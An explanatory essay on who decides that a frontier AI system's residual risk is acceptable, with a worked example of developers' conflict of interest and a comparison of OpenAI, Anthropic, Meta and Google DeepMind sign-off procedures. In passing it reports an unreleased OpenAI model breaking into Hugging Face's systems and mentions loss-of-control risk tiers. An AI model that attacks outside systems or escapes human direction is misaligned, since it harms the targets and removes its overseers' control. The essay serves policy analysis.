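# Who decides that the remaining risk of an AI system is acceptable when the developer profits from releasing it

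## Residual risk, its acceptance and the developer's conflict of interest

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Every technology leaves some, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. In aviation, a public regulator sets the limit. For the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the developer largely decides, and it earns revenue when it releases the system. The possible harms include catastrophes, such as large cyber attacks or biological weapons made with a model's help.

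In a hypothetical but ordinary release, a developer trains a new model and its staff test whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They find that it gives real help with several steps. Engineers train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter that blocks suspicious exchanges and start monitoring accounts. When the staff test again, most attempts fail, but a few determined testers still get through. A safety team describes the remaining risk in a report and judges the chance of a catastrophe to be very small. Executives compare the report with the company's own published rules and approve the launch, and customers start paying the same week.

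That sequence contains three tasks. The first is estimating the residual risk, meaning how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, given how well the safeguards actually work. The second is setting the acceptance criterion, the rule fixed beforehand for how much residual risk is tolerable. The third is deciding to proceed.

The main international standard on risk management, ISO 31000, separates these tasks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviewed and confirmed the current edition, *Risk management* (2018), in 2023. In the British printing, BSI's *Risk management* (2018), the organisation first specifies how much risk it may take. It then analyses likelihood, consequences and the effectiveness of existing controls. Finally, it chooses a safeguard, applies it, checks whether it worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is not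 acceptable, the organisation repeats these last steps.

It makes sense to separate estimating the risk, setting the criterion for accepting it, and deciding to proceed. The estimate is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it precisely, but the criterion depends on values and can't be settled by testing the model. A virologist may be excellent at estimating the risk and still have no special standing to decide how much danger the public should accept. Deciding to proceed requires authority over the product, which a company's executives have and its virologists usually lack.

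In the invented release, one company did all three, and it earned money only if the answer was yes. The criterion can also be hidden. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reported that no AI developer had explicitly set its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. Developers set it implicitly through the safeguards they chose, and most outsiders could not infer it from those. An outsider then cannot tell whether the company set its criterion before seeing the risk estimate or adjusted it afterwards to fit.

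### The terms

ISO 31000 is a guide for organisations managing risks of any kind to themselves. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, is for people who write safety requirements into product standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm.

Inherent risk is that combination with no safeguards in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that most mature safety-critical industries use both inherent and residual risk. In the invented release, the inherent risk comes from the model as it left training, when it would help anyone who asked. The residual risk comes from the model as customers get it, with its refusals, filter and monitoring in place.

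The amount of residual risk depends on the kind of safeguard. ISO/IEC rank designing the hazard out first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because even good guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions. For an AI system, an output filter is a guard. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data resembles designing the hazard out, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, although they add that developers cannot yet do it reliably.

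ISO has also published a vocabulary for risk management, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. It notes that residual risk can contain risk nobody has identified. This matters a good deal for a new technology, because the people exposed to the system also face hazards that the estimate leaves out because nobody thought of them.

The same vocabulary defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Because the decision must be informed, a developer that releases a model without estimating the risk has taken the risk without accepting it in this sense. Accepted risks also remain subject to monitoring and review, so approval at launch is not final.

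A criterion for acceptable risk can be very exact. Campos and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, set that figure. Calling a system "safe" depends on a limit of this kind, since ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Two people who accept different limits can therefore agree on every number in a risk report and still disagree about whether the system is safe.

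The two standards differ on whose values should set the criterion. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". In BSI's edition of ISO 31000, the criteria should reflect the organisation's own values, objectives and resources, and take into consideration its obligations and the views of stakeholders. The difference hardly matters when a company is deciding how well to insure its own warehouse. The ISO vocabulary defines risk tolerance as readiness to "bear" the residual risk in pursuit of one's objectives, which suits a case like the warehouse, where whoever decides also bears the loss, but not an AI catastrophe, where most of the loss would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Another note in the vocabulary covers the general problem that a threat to one party may be an opportunity for another. A developer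 could still follow ISO 31000 conscientiously and arrive at a criterion that mainly suits itself. Ziosi and colleagues use the structure of ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for content, because they consider protecting human life the main objective with these systems.

A safety margin is a gap between the estimated risk and the tolerable limit, to allow for error. If the limit is a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and the true risk might be twice the estimate, a developer with an adequate margin stops at an estimated 0.25%. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin that allows for models that improve after the assessment, tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that users get round.

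The document that can bring estimate and criterion together is the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it, in essence, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four parts:

- The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In their illustration, the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
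- The arguments connect the facts about the system to those objectives.
- The evidence, such as test results, supports the arguments.
- The scope fixes the conditions under which the whole thing holds, for instance a particular set of users and safeguards.

A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, perhaps a board or a regulator. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly think they do, and that critics accuse them of giving false assurance. They are useful for the question of who decides because the objectives are written down, so a reader can dispute them separately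 from the evidence.

British law has a further test, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It dates from a 1949 case about securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the test to its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and must take the measure unless these would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An owner would have to spend £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, but not to spare five people bruised knees. HSE expects that the remaining risk will sometimes cause harm. The owner does the weighing, but HSE inspectors judge the result without considering whether the particular firm can afford the measure, and the courts have the final say.

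### A conflict of interest is a position

Someone has a conflict of interest when their own gain could sway a judgement they owe to others, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company has one when that company appears in her court. She steps aside even though she may be capable of ruling against the company, and people don't see this as an admission of bias.

The developer is in a similar position. Its judgement about residual risk affects people who never bought the product and cannot inspect it, and it gains from a low risk estimate or a lenient criterion. The conflict comes from the revenue and from holding all three tasks at once, regardless of the character of its staff.

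A developer's conflict of interest is easily confused with bad faith, incompetence or honest error. A developer acts in bad faith if it knows that the risk exceeds its limit and conceals this. It is incompetent if it lacks the skill or tools to estimate the risk decently. It makes an honest error if capable people, using good methods on thin evidence, get the estimate wrong. A government laboratory with nothing to sell could fail in any of these ways, and a developer can have a conflict of interest for years without doing so.

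The distinction affects what counts as evidence. A catastrophe would not prove that money had swayed the developer's judgement, since an honest error could have had the same result. A record without catastrophes would not rule out that influence either, because even if every release carried a true 1% chance of catastrophe, about 99 in 100 would pass without one. The definition leaves open the empirical question of whether financial stakes distort safety judgements.

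### A worked example

This example uses invented figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates for any real company.

A firm is deciding whether to release a model. Release will earn the firm $10bn and bring everyone else $40bn in benefits, so society as a whole gains $50bn. A catastrophe would cost society $10tn, including the firm's own loss, which cannot exceed the $500bn the firm is worth. For simplicity, the benefits arrive whether or not the catastrophe happens, and everyone judges by average outcomes.

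Release is worth it on average as long as the gain exceeds the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the loss. The break-even chance is therefore the gain divided by the loss:

- for the firm, $10bn ÷ $500bn = 2%
- for society, $50bn ÷ $10,000bn = 0.5%

Both should want the release below 0.5% and refuse it above 2%. Between those figures, one should want it and the other should refuse it. The table gives the average result at one point in each range, in billions of dollars.

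| True chance of catastrophe | Firm | Everyone else | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | +8.5 | +11.5 | +20 |
| 1% | +5 | −55 | −50 |
| 3% | −5 | −245 | −250 |

At a 1% risk, the firm expects to gain $5bn from a release that costs everyone else $55bn on average. The firm therefore accepts a risk that the public should refuse, even though its risk estimate and arithmetic are both correct.

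The firm's break-even risk is four times society's, 2% against 0.5%, because the firm collects 20% of the gain from release but bears only 5% of the loss from a catastrophe. If the two shares were equal, the firm and society would break even at the same risk. The gap can also reverse. If the release brought everyone else $490bn instead of $40bn, perhaps through new medicines, society would break even at 5%, and a firm that stopped at 2% would hold back releases that the public should want. Someone who thinks developers are too cautious can therefore accept the model and dispute only the numbers.

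Now suppose the firm underestimates the risk by half. It still applies its 2% criterion, but it estimates a true risk of 4% as 2%, so it accepts true risks of up to 4%. At a 4% risk, society loses $350bn on average. The firm's criterion is four times the one society should use, and the true risk is twice the firm's estimate, so the firm accepts up to eight times the risk that society should.

These are two separate faults. One is that costs fall on others, which distorts the criterion. The other is a biased estimate. Curing one leaves the other in place:

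- Suppose an unbiased outsider makes the estimate and the firm keeps its own criterion. The firm accepts true risks up to 2%.
- Suppose a public body sets the criterion at 0.5% and the firm goes on halving its estimates. The firm accepts true risks up to 1%.

Both changes are needed to bring the accepted risk down to 0.5%. A safety margin could partly replace the independent estimate, since a public body that knew the firm halved its estimates could set the nominal limit at 0.25%. But the body would have to know the size of the bias, and measuring that is much of the purpose of an independent estimate.

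The firm's owners also have a selfish reason to correct the biased estimates, but not to tighten the criterion. When the true risk is between 2% and 4%, the biased firm goes ahead with releases that lose it money on average. At 3%, the average loss is $5bn, so purely selfish owners would pay something for honest estimates. They have no such reason to want a stricter criterion, because every release at a true risk between 0.5% and 2% makes them richer on average. Better internal science could plausibly lower the highest true risk at which this firm releases from 4% to 2%. To lower it from 2% to 0.5%, somebody has to change what the firm stands to lose, make it count other people's losses, or have someone else set the criterion.

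### What the example leaves out

The example makes the extreme assumption that a catastrophe costs the firm everything it has. Real courts might take less, for instance because nobody could prove which model the attackers had used. If the firm expected to lose only half its value, its break-even chance of catastrophe would rise from 2% to 4%. Courts could not take more than the firm has, so $9.5tn of the damage would go uncompensated whatever the law provided. Liability should work better for accidents small enough for the firm to pay for. If the firm could somehow be made to answer for the full $10tn, it would carry the whole loss but collect only a fifth of the gain. It would then break even at 0.1% and refuse some releases that would leave society better off.

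Reputation gives the firm a reason to be careful that the arithmetic leaves out. The firm can lose customers over an embarrassing incident well short of catastrophe, and fear of such an incident may lead it to strengthen safeguards that also make a catastrophe less likely. This helps only with harms that customers can see and trace to the product. A firm can also damage its reputation by launching late.

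The model also leaves out any sense of mission. The people who run the firm may care about strangers. If they weighed everyone's gains and losses equally with their own, their break-even chance would be society's 0.5%, and the biased estimate would be the only remaining problem. But a sense of mission can also make them more willing to release. Leaders who believe that the world is better off with their system than with a rival's will count that as an extra benefit of release, which is also the choice that brings in revenue.

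Finally, the example treats a 2% chance of losing $500bn as no worse than the certain loss of $10bn. Many owners would consider the first worse because it could end the company. If they gave the company's destruction double weight, the highest chance they would accept is 1%. The public may feel the same way about catastrophic losses. HSE tells its inspectors that society has a greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each. If society also gave the catastrophe double weight, its break-even chance would fall to 0.25%, which would restore the fourfold gap.

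## How company frameworks decide that residual risk is acceptable

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared developers' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve AI developers had published one by December 2025. Most of the frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for them, and adds safeguards when a model has one. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds of this kind, and that nine set conditions for calling off a release.

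A capability threshold applies to the model without its safeguards, so it is a proxy for inherent risk. A model that crosses one needs protection, but the threshold doesn't specify how much risk may remain once that protection is working. The developer still needs an acceptance criterion and someone to apply it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all name the people who do this, normally executives or senior staff of the company.

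### OpenAI

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses Californian law and the EU's code of practice. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The Governance Framework covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1bn of damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyber attack that cost $5bn would therefore count under the Governance Framework but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

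The Governance Framework sorts models into risk tiers. For chemical and biological weapons, a tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help. A tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A tier 3 model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can itself carry out the whole process of making a biological threat once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI has similar tiers for cyber attacks and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has set no tiers for large-scale manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may handle better.

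OpenAI starts with automated tests to place a model in a tier. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a new tier. Such a score can prompt a closer look, and OpenAI can add evidence from human experts and outside testers. People then decide the tier by making a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, including how good the tests were.

OpenAI then considers the scale and probability of the remaining harm, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This record is useful because it lists what the company should watch for after launch, but the document never states what level of risk is acceptable,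 so the company has no limit to apply.

OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins". Its only example concerns the earlier judgement about capability. If the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. It did this in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the upper threshold for cyber attacks. The rule is cautious because doubt leads to stronger safeguards. But a margin on the residual risk would have to apply to the later judgement of how well those safeguards work once they are in place, and OpenAI does not say how large that margin is.

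The Governance Framework does not name the person who approves a release. It makes a US and an Irish legal entity responsible for compliance, gives the Irish company's board oversight for EU purposes, and refers the reader to the Preparedness Framework for the rest.

In the Preparedness Framework, the central body is the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Staff first send it a Capabilities Report with the test results. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and an assessment of the residual risk. The group considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or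 find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. It could do any of these in the invented release, where a few determined testers still got through the filter.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, can approve or reject the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The person who runs the business therefore also decides whether to accept the residual risk, with advice from the group that examines it most closely.

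The advisory group also considers the baseline risk from rival models that have crossed the same thresholds, so its judgement is partly about marginal risk. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do not require approval from anyone more senior than usual.

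OpenAI decides when to involve outsiders. Under the Governance Framework, the company "may solicit" expert input on the risk or the safeguards. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing if OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and good testing is available. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, and it includes any opinion they give in its review. For major releases, OpenAI says it will publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for deploying, with redactions to protect intellectual property or safety.

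### OpenAI's rules after summer 2026

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then the company suspected that Astra had reached the upper cyber threshold, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not yet specify safeguards for a model that reached Critical, its upper threshold. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model got there, and it was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cyber security in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 framework. The same announcement described the safeguards that Astra required,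 so at least part of the standard for the most dangerous class of model first appeared in a blog post about one model that OpenAI was preparing to release.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by mid-November, but it has described some practices that may go into it. In late September, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quoted the company as saying that it treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and is working on a framework to codify its practices. By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers.

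The November post describes the sign-off more loosely than the 2025 framework does. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report on every covered model before release. In the post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This may only mean that the group does not look at every small step now that there are reviews at several stages, and a blog post is not a rule. But the post is OpenAI's most recent account, and it leaves unclear which decisions must reach the group.

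There is also some doubt about who makes the estimates. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Financial Times claim that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, though OpenAI said the team remained. The article describes the team as the one that assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. If other teams now do this work, the written procedure could stay the same while different people produce the evidence.

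### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, relies on a separate document, the Risk Report. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some that only its staff use. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of that model. A model that is only slightly more capable can be released under the existing report.

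Each report first describes the catastrophes Anthropic considered, what its models can do and tend to do, and the safeguards in place. It then analyses the risk that remains after those safeguards for each kind of catastrophe, and the overall level of risk. Finally, Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

The acceptance criterion applies at that last step. Anthropic says it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". In the worked example, this is society's criterion, not the firm's, so the policy starts from the right one. But Anthropic weighs the benefits and costs itself, and there is no figure at which the costs would count as too high. A company that sincerely followed this rule but overestimated the good its models do would accept too much risk.

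The policy also has a table that lists two sets of measures for each capability threshold. The first set is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second is what it recommends for the whole industry, which is typically to make a strong argument that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second set unilaterally. In versions before 3.0, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

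Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Other staff criticise it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of the company's directors.

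The order changes when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk. The company may conclude that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, but want to go ahead because rivals would create most of that risk anyway. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. Even so, it makes the most convenient reason for accepting a high risk harder to use. OpenAI's equivalent rule requires a public statement and a comparison with the rival, but no additional approval.

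### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and contains significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for a review.

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress in general has at least doubled its pace, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. These conditions are very demanding. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself trigger a mandatory review of the report on that model, however much of the report Anthropic had redacted.

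Anthropic also decides when a model has met the conditions, and it adjusted them in July 2026. Under version 3.4, it would not regard the threshold as crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic chose this rule because the threshold should capture the start of a runaway acceleration, which level progress would not show. That is a reasonable way to define runaway acceleration, but the same threshold also determines when outsiders must review a heavily redacted report, and the need for that review does not obviously depend on the pace of progress across the industry.

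Redactions count as significant if readers of the public version could no longer meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare a report's redactions significant on their own, so the executives cannot block such a finding.

The Trust gained the power to ask for a review in version 3.2, in April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the same version also let the Trust approve the company's choice of reviewers and required regular briefings for it. The review may be private and may cover only some sections. A request from the Trust is the only route to an outside review that does not depend on a model's abilities or on how much the company has removed from its report.

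Anthropic chooses the reviewers in consultation with the board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and an incentive to be candid. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic.

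Reviewers see almost everything, because Anthropic may withhold only what it needs to for legal reasons. They assess the reasoning, list their disagreements and say whether the redactions in the public version are fair. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. But they receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and Trust look at the report, and may require this later. For now, the company can approve the report before the review is finished, though a hostile review could embarrass it or lead it to reconsider.

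Anthropic publishes a version of the report with parts removed for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It discloses each redaction and tries to give a short reason. At least 200 employees receive the complete report. Before July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received it too, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

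### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind begins with inherent risk. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes, defines thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets them by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. A model reaches the lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

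This threshold refers to expected harm, so it is closer to a statement of risk than OpenAI's description of what a novice could do, but it still describes the danger before safeguards. The next steps in Google DeepMind's framework are measures to prevent theft and misuse of the model. According to METR, the framework also contains conditions for halting deployment and development if the company cannot put those measures in place in time. The company can therefore accept the risk and continue only if the safeguards are adequate.

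Meta links inherent and residual risk most directly, by rating both on one scale. Under version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta first tests a model, usually without safeguards, and rates its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. A high rating means that releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario that ends in catastrophe. Meta then adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It may release a high-risk model only if the safeguards reduce the risk to the moderate level, at which the model could not substantially contribute to any such scenario. Whether a contribution is substantial remains a matter of judgement.

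The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk control most of this process. They assign the first rating. Research or product teams review the second assessment, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed, and then one of the two officials approves the release, asks for more information or requires further safeguards. However, in its section on accountability, Meta makes the director responsible for deployments "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer", so the director may not be able to approve a release alone. The director also carries out the risk assessments and is responsible for updating the framework. The same office is therefore responsible for estimating the risk, setting the criterion and deciding whether to proceed, under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer.

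Meta publishes a preparedness report for each release that gives its results, its safeguards and the reasons for its decision. Meta may remove trade secrets from the report, and it explains why as far as it can without creating undue risk. Outside experts take part where Meta considers it appropriate.

xAI and Magic, a smaller company, rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores to express their thresholds, while METR found that most other developers do not. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that methods for assessing these risks are still developing and that a company needs flexibility.

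### The sign-off procedures compared

The table compares the three companies whose sign-off procedures appear above. "Overrule" includes any power to block a decision or to change it before it takes effect.

| | Who estimates the risk | Who sets the criterion | Who signs off | Who can overrule | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Company staff; the Safety Advisory Group judges their reports | The company; its legal department oversees changes to the Governance Framework | Chief executive or delegate | Leadership can reject the group's advice; a board committee oversees leadership | Test results and reasons for major releases, with redactions; outside testing is optional |
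| **Anthropic** | Company specialists, with comments from other staff and usually from outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must both approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise they hear afterwards | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months; outside reviewers see nearly all of it when a review takes place |
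| **Meta** | Director of Alignment and Risk, with teams from several disciplines | The company; the director is responsible for updates | Chief AI Officer, or the director | Chief AI Officer supervises the director; the board oversees compliance | A redacted preparedness report in connection with each release |

No outsider signs off on the risk in any of the three frameworks. The closest thing to an outside veto is the Trust's role at Anthropic when marginal risk matters, but the independence of such trusts and boards is a separate question.

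The column on the criterion matters as much as the one on signatures, because a company may be able to change a rule it finds inconvenient. At Anthropic, the two people who approve Risk Reports also propose changes to the policy, but they need the board's agreement. At OpenAI, the heads of several departments and the advisory group can propose changes to the Governance Framework. The legal department decides which changes the company needs and presents the important ones to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish board "for oversight". OpenAI does not say whether either could reject them. It publishes important changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

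The second version of Meta's framework changed both the risk thresholds and the rule for stopping development. In the first version, as METR quotes it, the thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, while in the second they generally depend on whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. The new test is stricter, since a model can contribute to an attack that would have been possible without it. In the first version, Meta also promised to stop development if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk. Under the second, Meta continues development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The two rules might lead to the same result, but the newer one leaves more to Meta's judgement when stopping would cost it most.

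### How the frameworks treat the company's commercial stake

OpenAI's Governance Framework does not mention the company's revenue or describe its position as a conflict of interest. The nearest passage in the Preparedness Framework is an instruction for the Safety Advisory Group to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Avoiding needless disruption is sensible for any company, but the framework has no matching instruction to guard against pressure to meet a launch date. The advisers are also leaders of the company that wants to launch.

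Anthropic comes closest to acknowledging the problem. Alongside its Risk Reports, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and says that work on them can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". By publishing the goals and grading its own progress, the company hopes to push itself to do work it might otherwise put off. The goals are not binding. Anthropic also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, which gives outsiders another way to learn if money has influenced a decision.

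Anthropic's policy excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company from serving as an outside reviewer. It calls these "conflicts of interest", and the concern is that such reviewers might not be candid about the risks. A chief executive with shares in the company could not be a reviewer. The same reasoning applies more strongly to the people who accept the risk, because their decision, unlike a reviewer's, takes effect. Anthropic has no comparable rule for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer when they approve a report, although the Trust's powers to request reviews and approve reviewers can be seen as a partial answer.

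Anthropic also writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which safety arguments were adequate, because developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It does not mention that each developer profits when its own argument is judged adequate.

Meta's framework allows commercial considerations to limit its safeguards. For a model at the critical level, Meta promises stricter access controls to prevent theft or tampering, as far as these are technically feasible and "commercially practicable". It does not define that term. Britain's HSE inspectors, by contrast, ignore whether the particular firm can afford a measure. Meta names its own Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk to oversee the access controls.

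## The view that the developer should decide under internal checks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all keep the final decision inside the company. Defenders of this arrangement argue that the developer knows the system best, can act fastest, can keep dangerous details secret, and has a mission and a reputation to protect. They add that if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may just take the lead.

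Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both OpenAI's business and the non-profit foundation that controls it. He testified in Musk v. Altman that the business is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the remark as a cause for concern. But the remark also expresses the argument that the developer should decide because the people who trained a model and built its safeguards are well placed to know where both are weak.

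Developers can also change their methods quickly. In October 2024, Anthropic decided against requiring even its own board to approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed so often. An outside authority would presumably find it even harder to keep up. Secrecy also matters, because a full account of how a model's safeguards fail would help an attacker. Anthropic gives this as one reason for removing material from its public Risk Reports.

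The argument from mission and reputation rests on the company's public promises. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic's stock market filing describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that some decisions may conflict with their financial interests. Public promises can also speed up safety work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 recalls that one goal was to create "forcing functions". A company that has publicly called a model unsafe without certain safeguards has a reason to build them in time.

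Most of this supports giving the developer a large part in estimating the risk. It gives much less support to letting the developer set the criterion, which depends on values. Speed matters most when a company has to shut something down, and a developer could keep the power to do that even if someone else had to approve releases. Secrecy is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but Anthropic already plans to show outside reviewers nearly all of it.

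The developer's knowledge also has gaps. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI took a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. An outsider might have done no better, but the developer's advantage in knowledge depends on its monitoring the system.

### The argument from competitors

The remaining argument, that stopping alone could make the world less safe, led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. Until February 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge. Anthropic said it was responding to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but anyone who does so alone loses out.

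The argument has five premises. Anthropic states the first three more or less openly, and the other two are needed to reach the conclusion:

1. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, not on any one of them.
2. If a careful developer paused, others would carry on with weaker protections.
3. The careful developer would then fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, while the least careful developers set the pace.
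4. This would add more risk than the pause removed.
5. The developer making the argument really is one of the careful ones.

It follows that the developer should not promise to pause regardless of what others do.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is a prediction, and Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that the predicted situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The third depends on how long the pause lasts. A developer probably keeps its staff and most of its customers if it stops for three weeks to repair a filter, but may lose them if it stops for two years.

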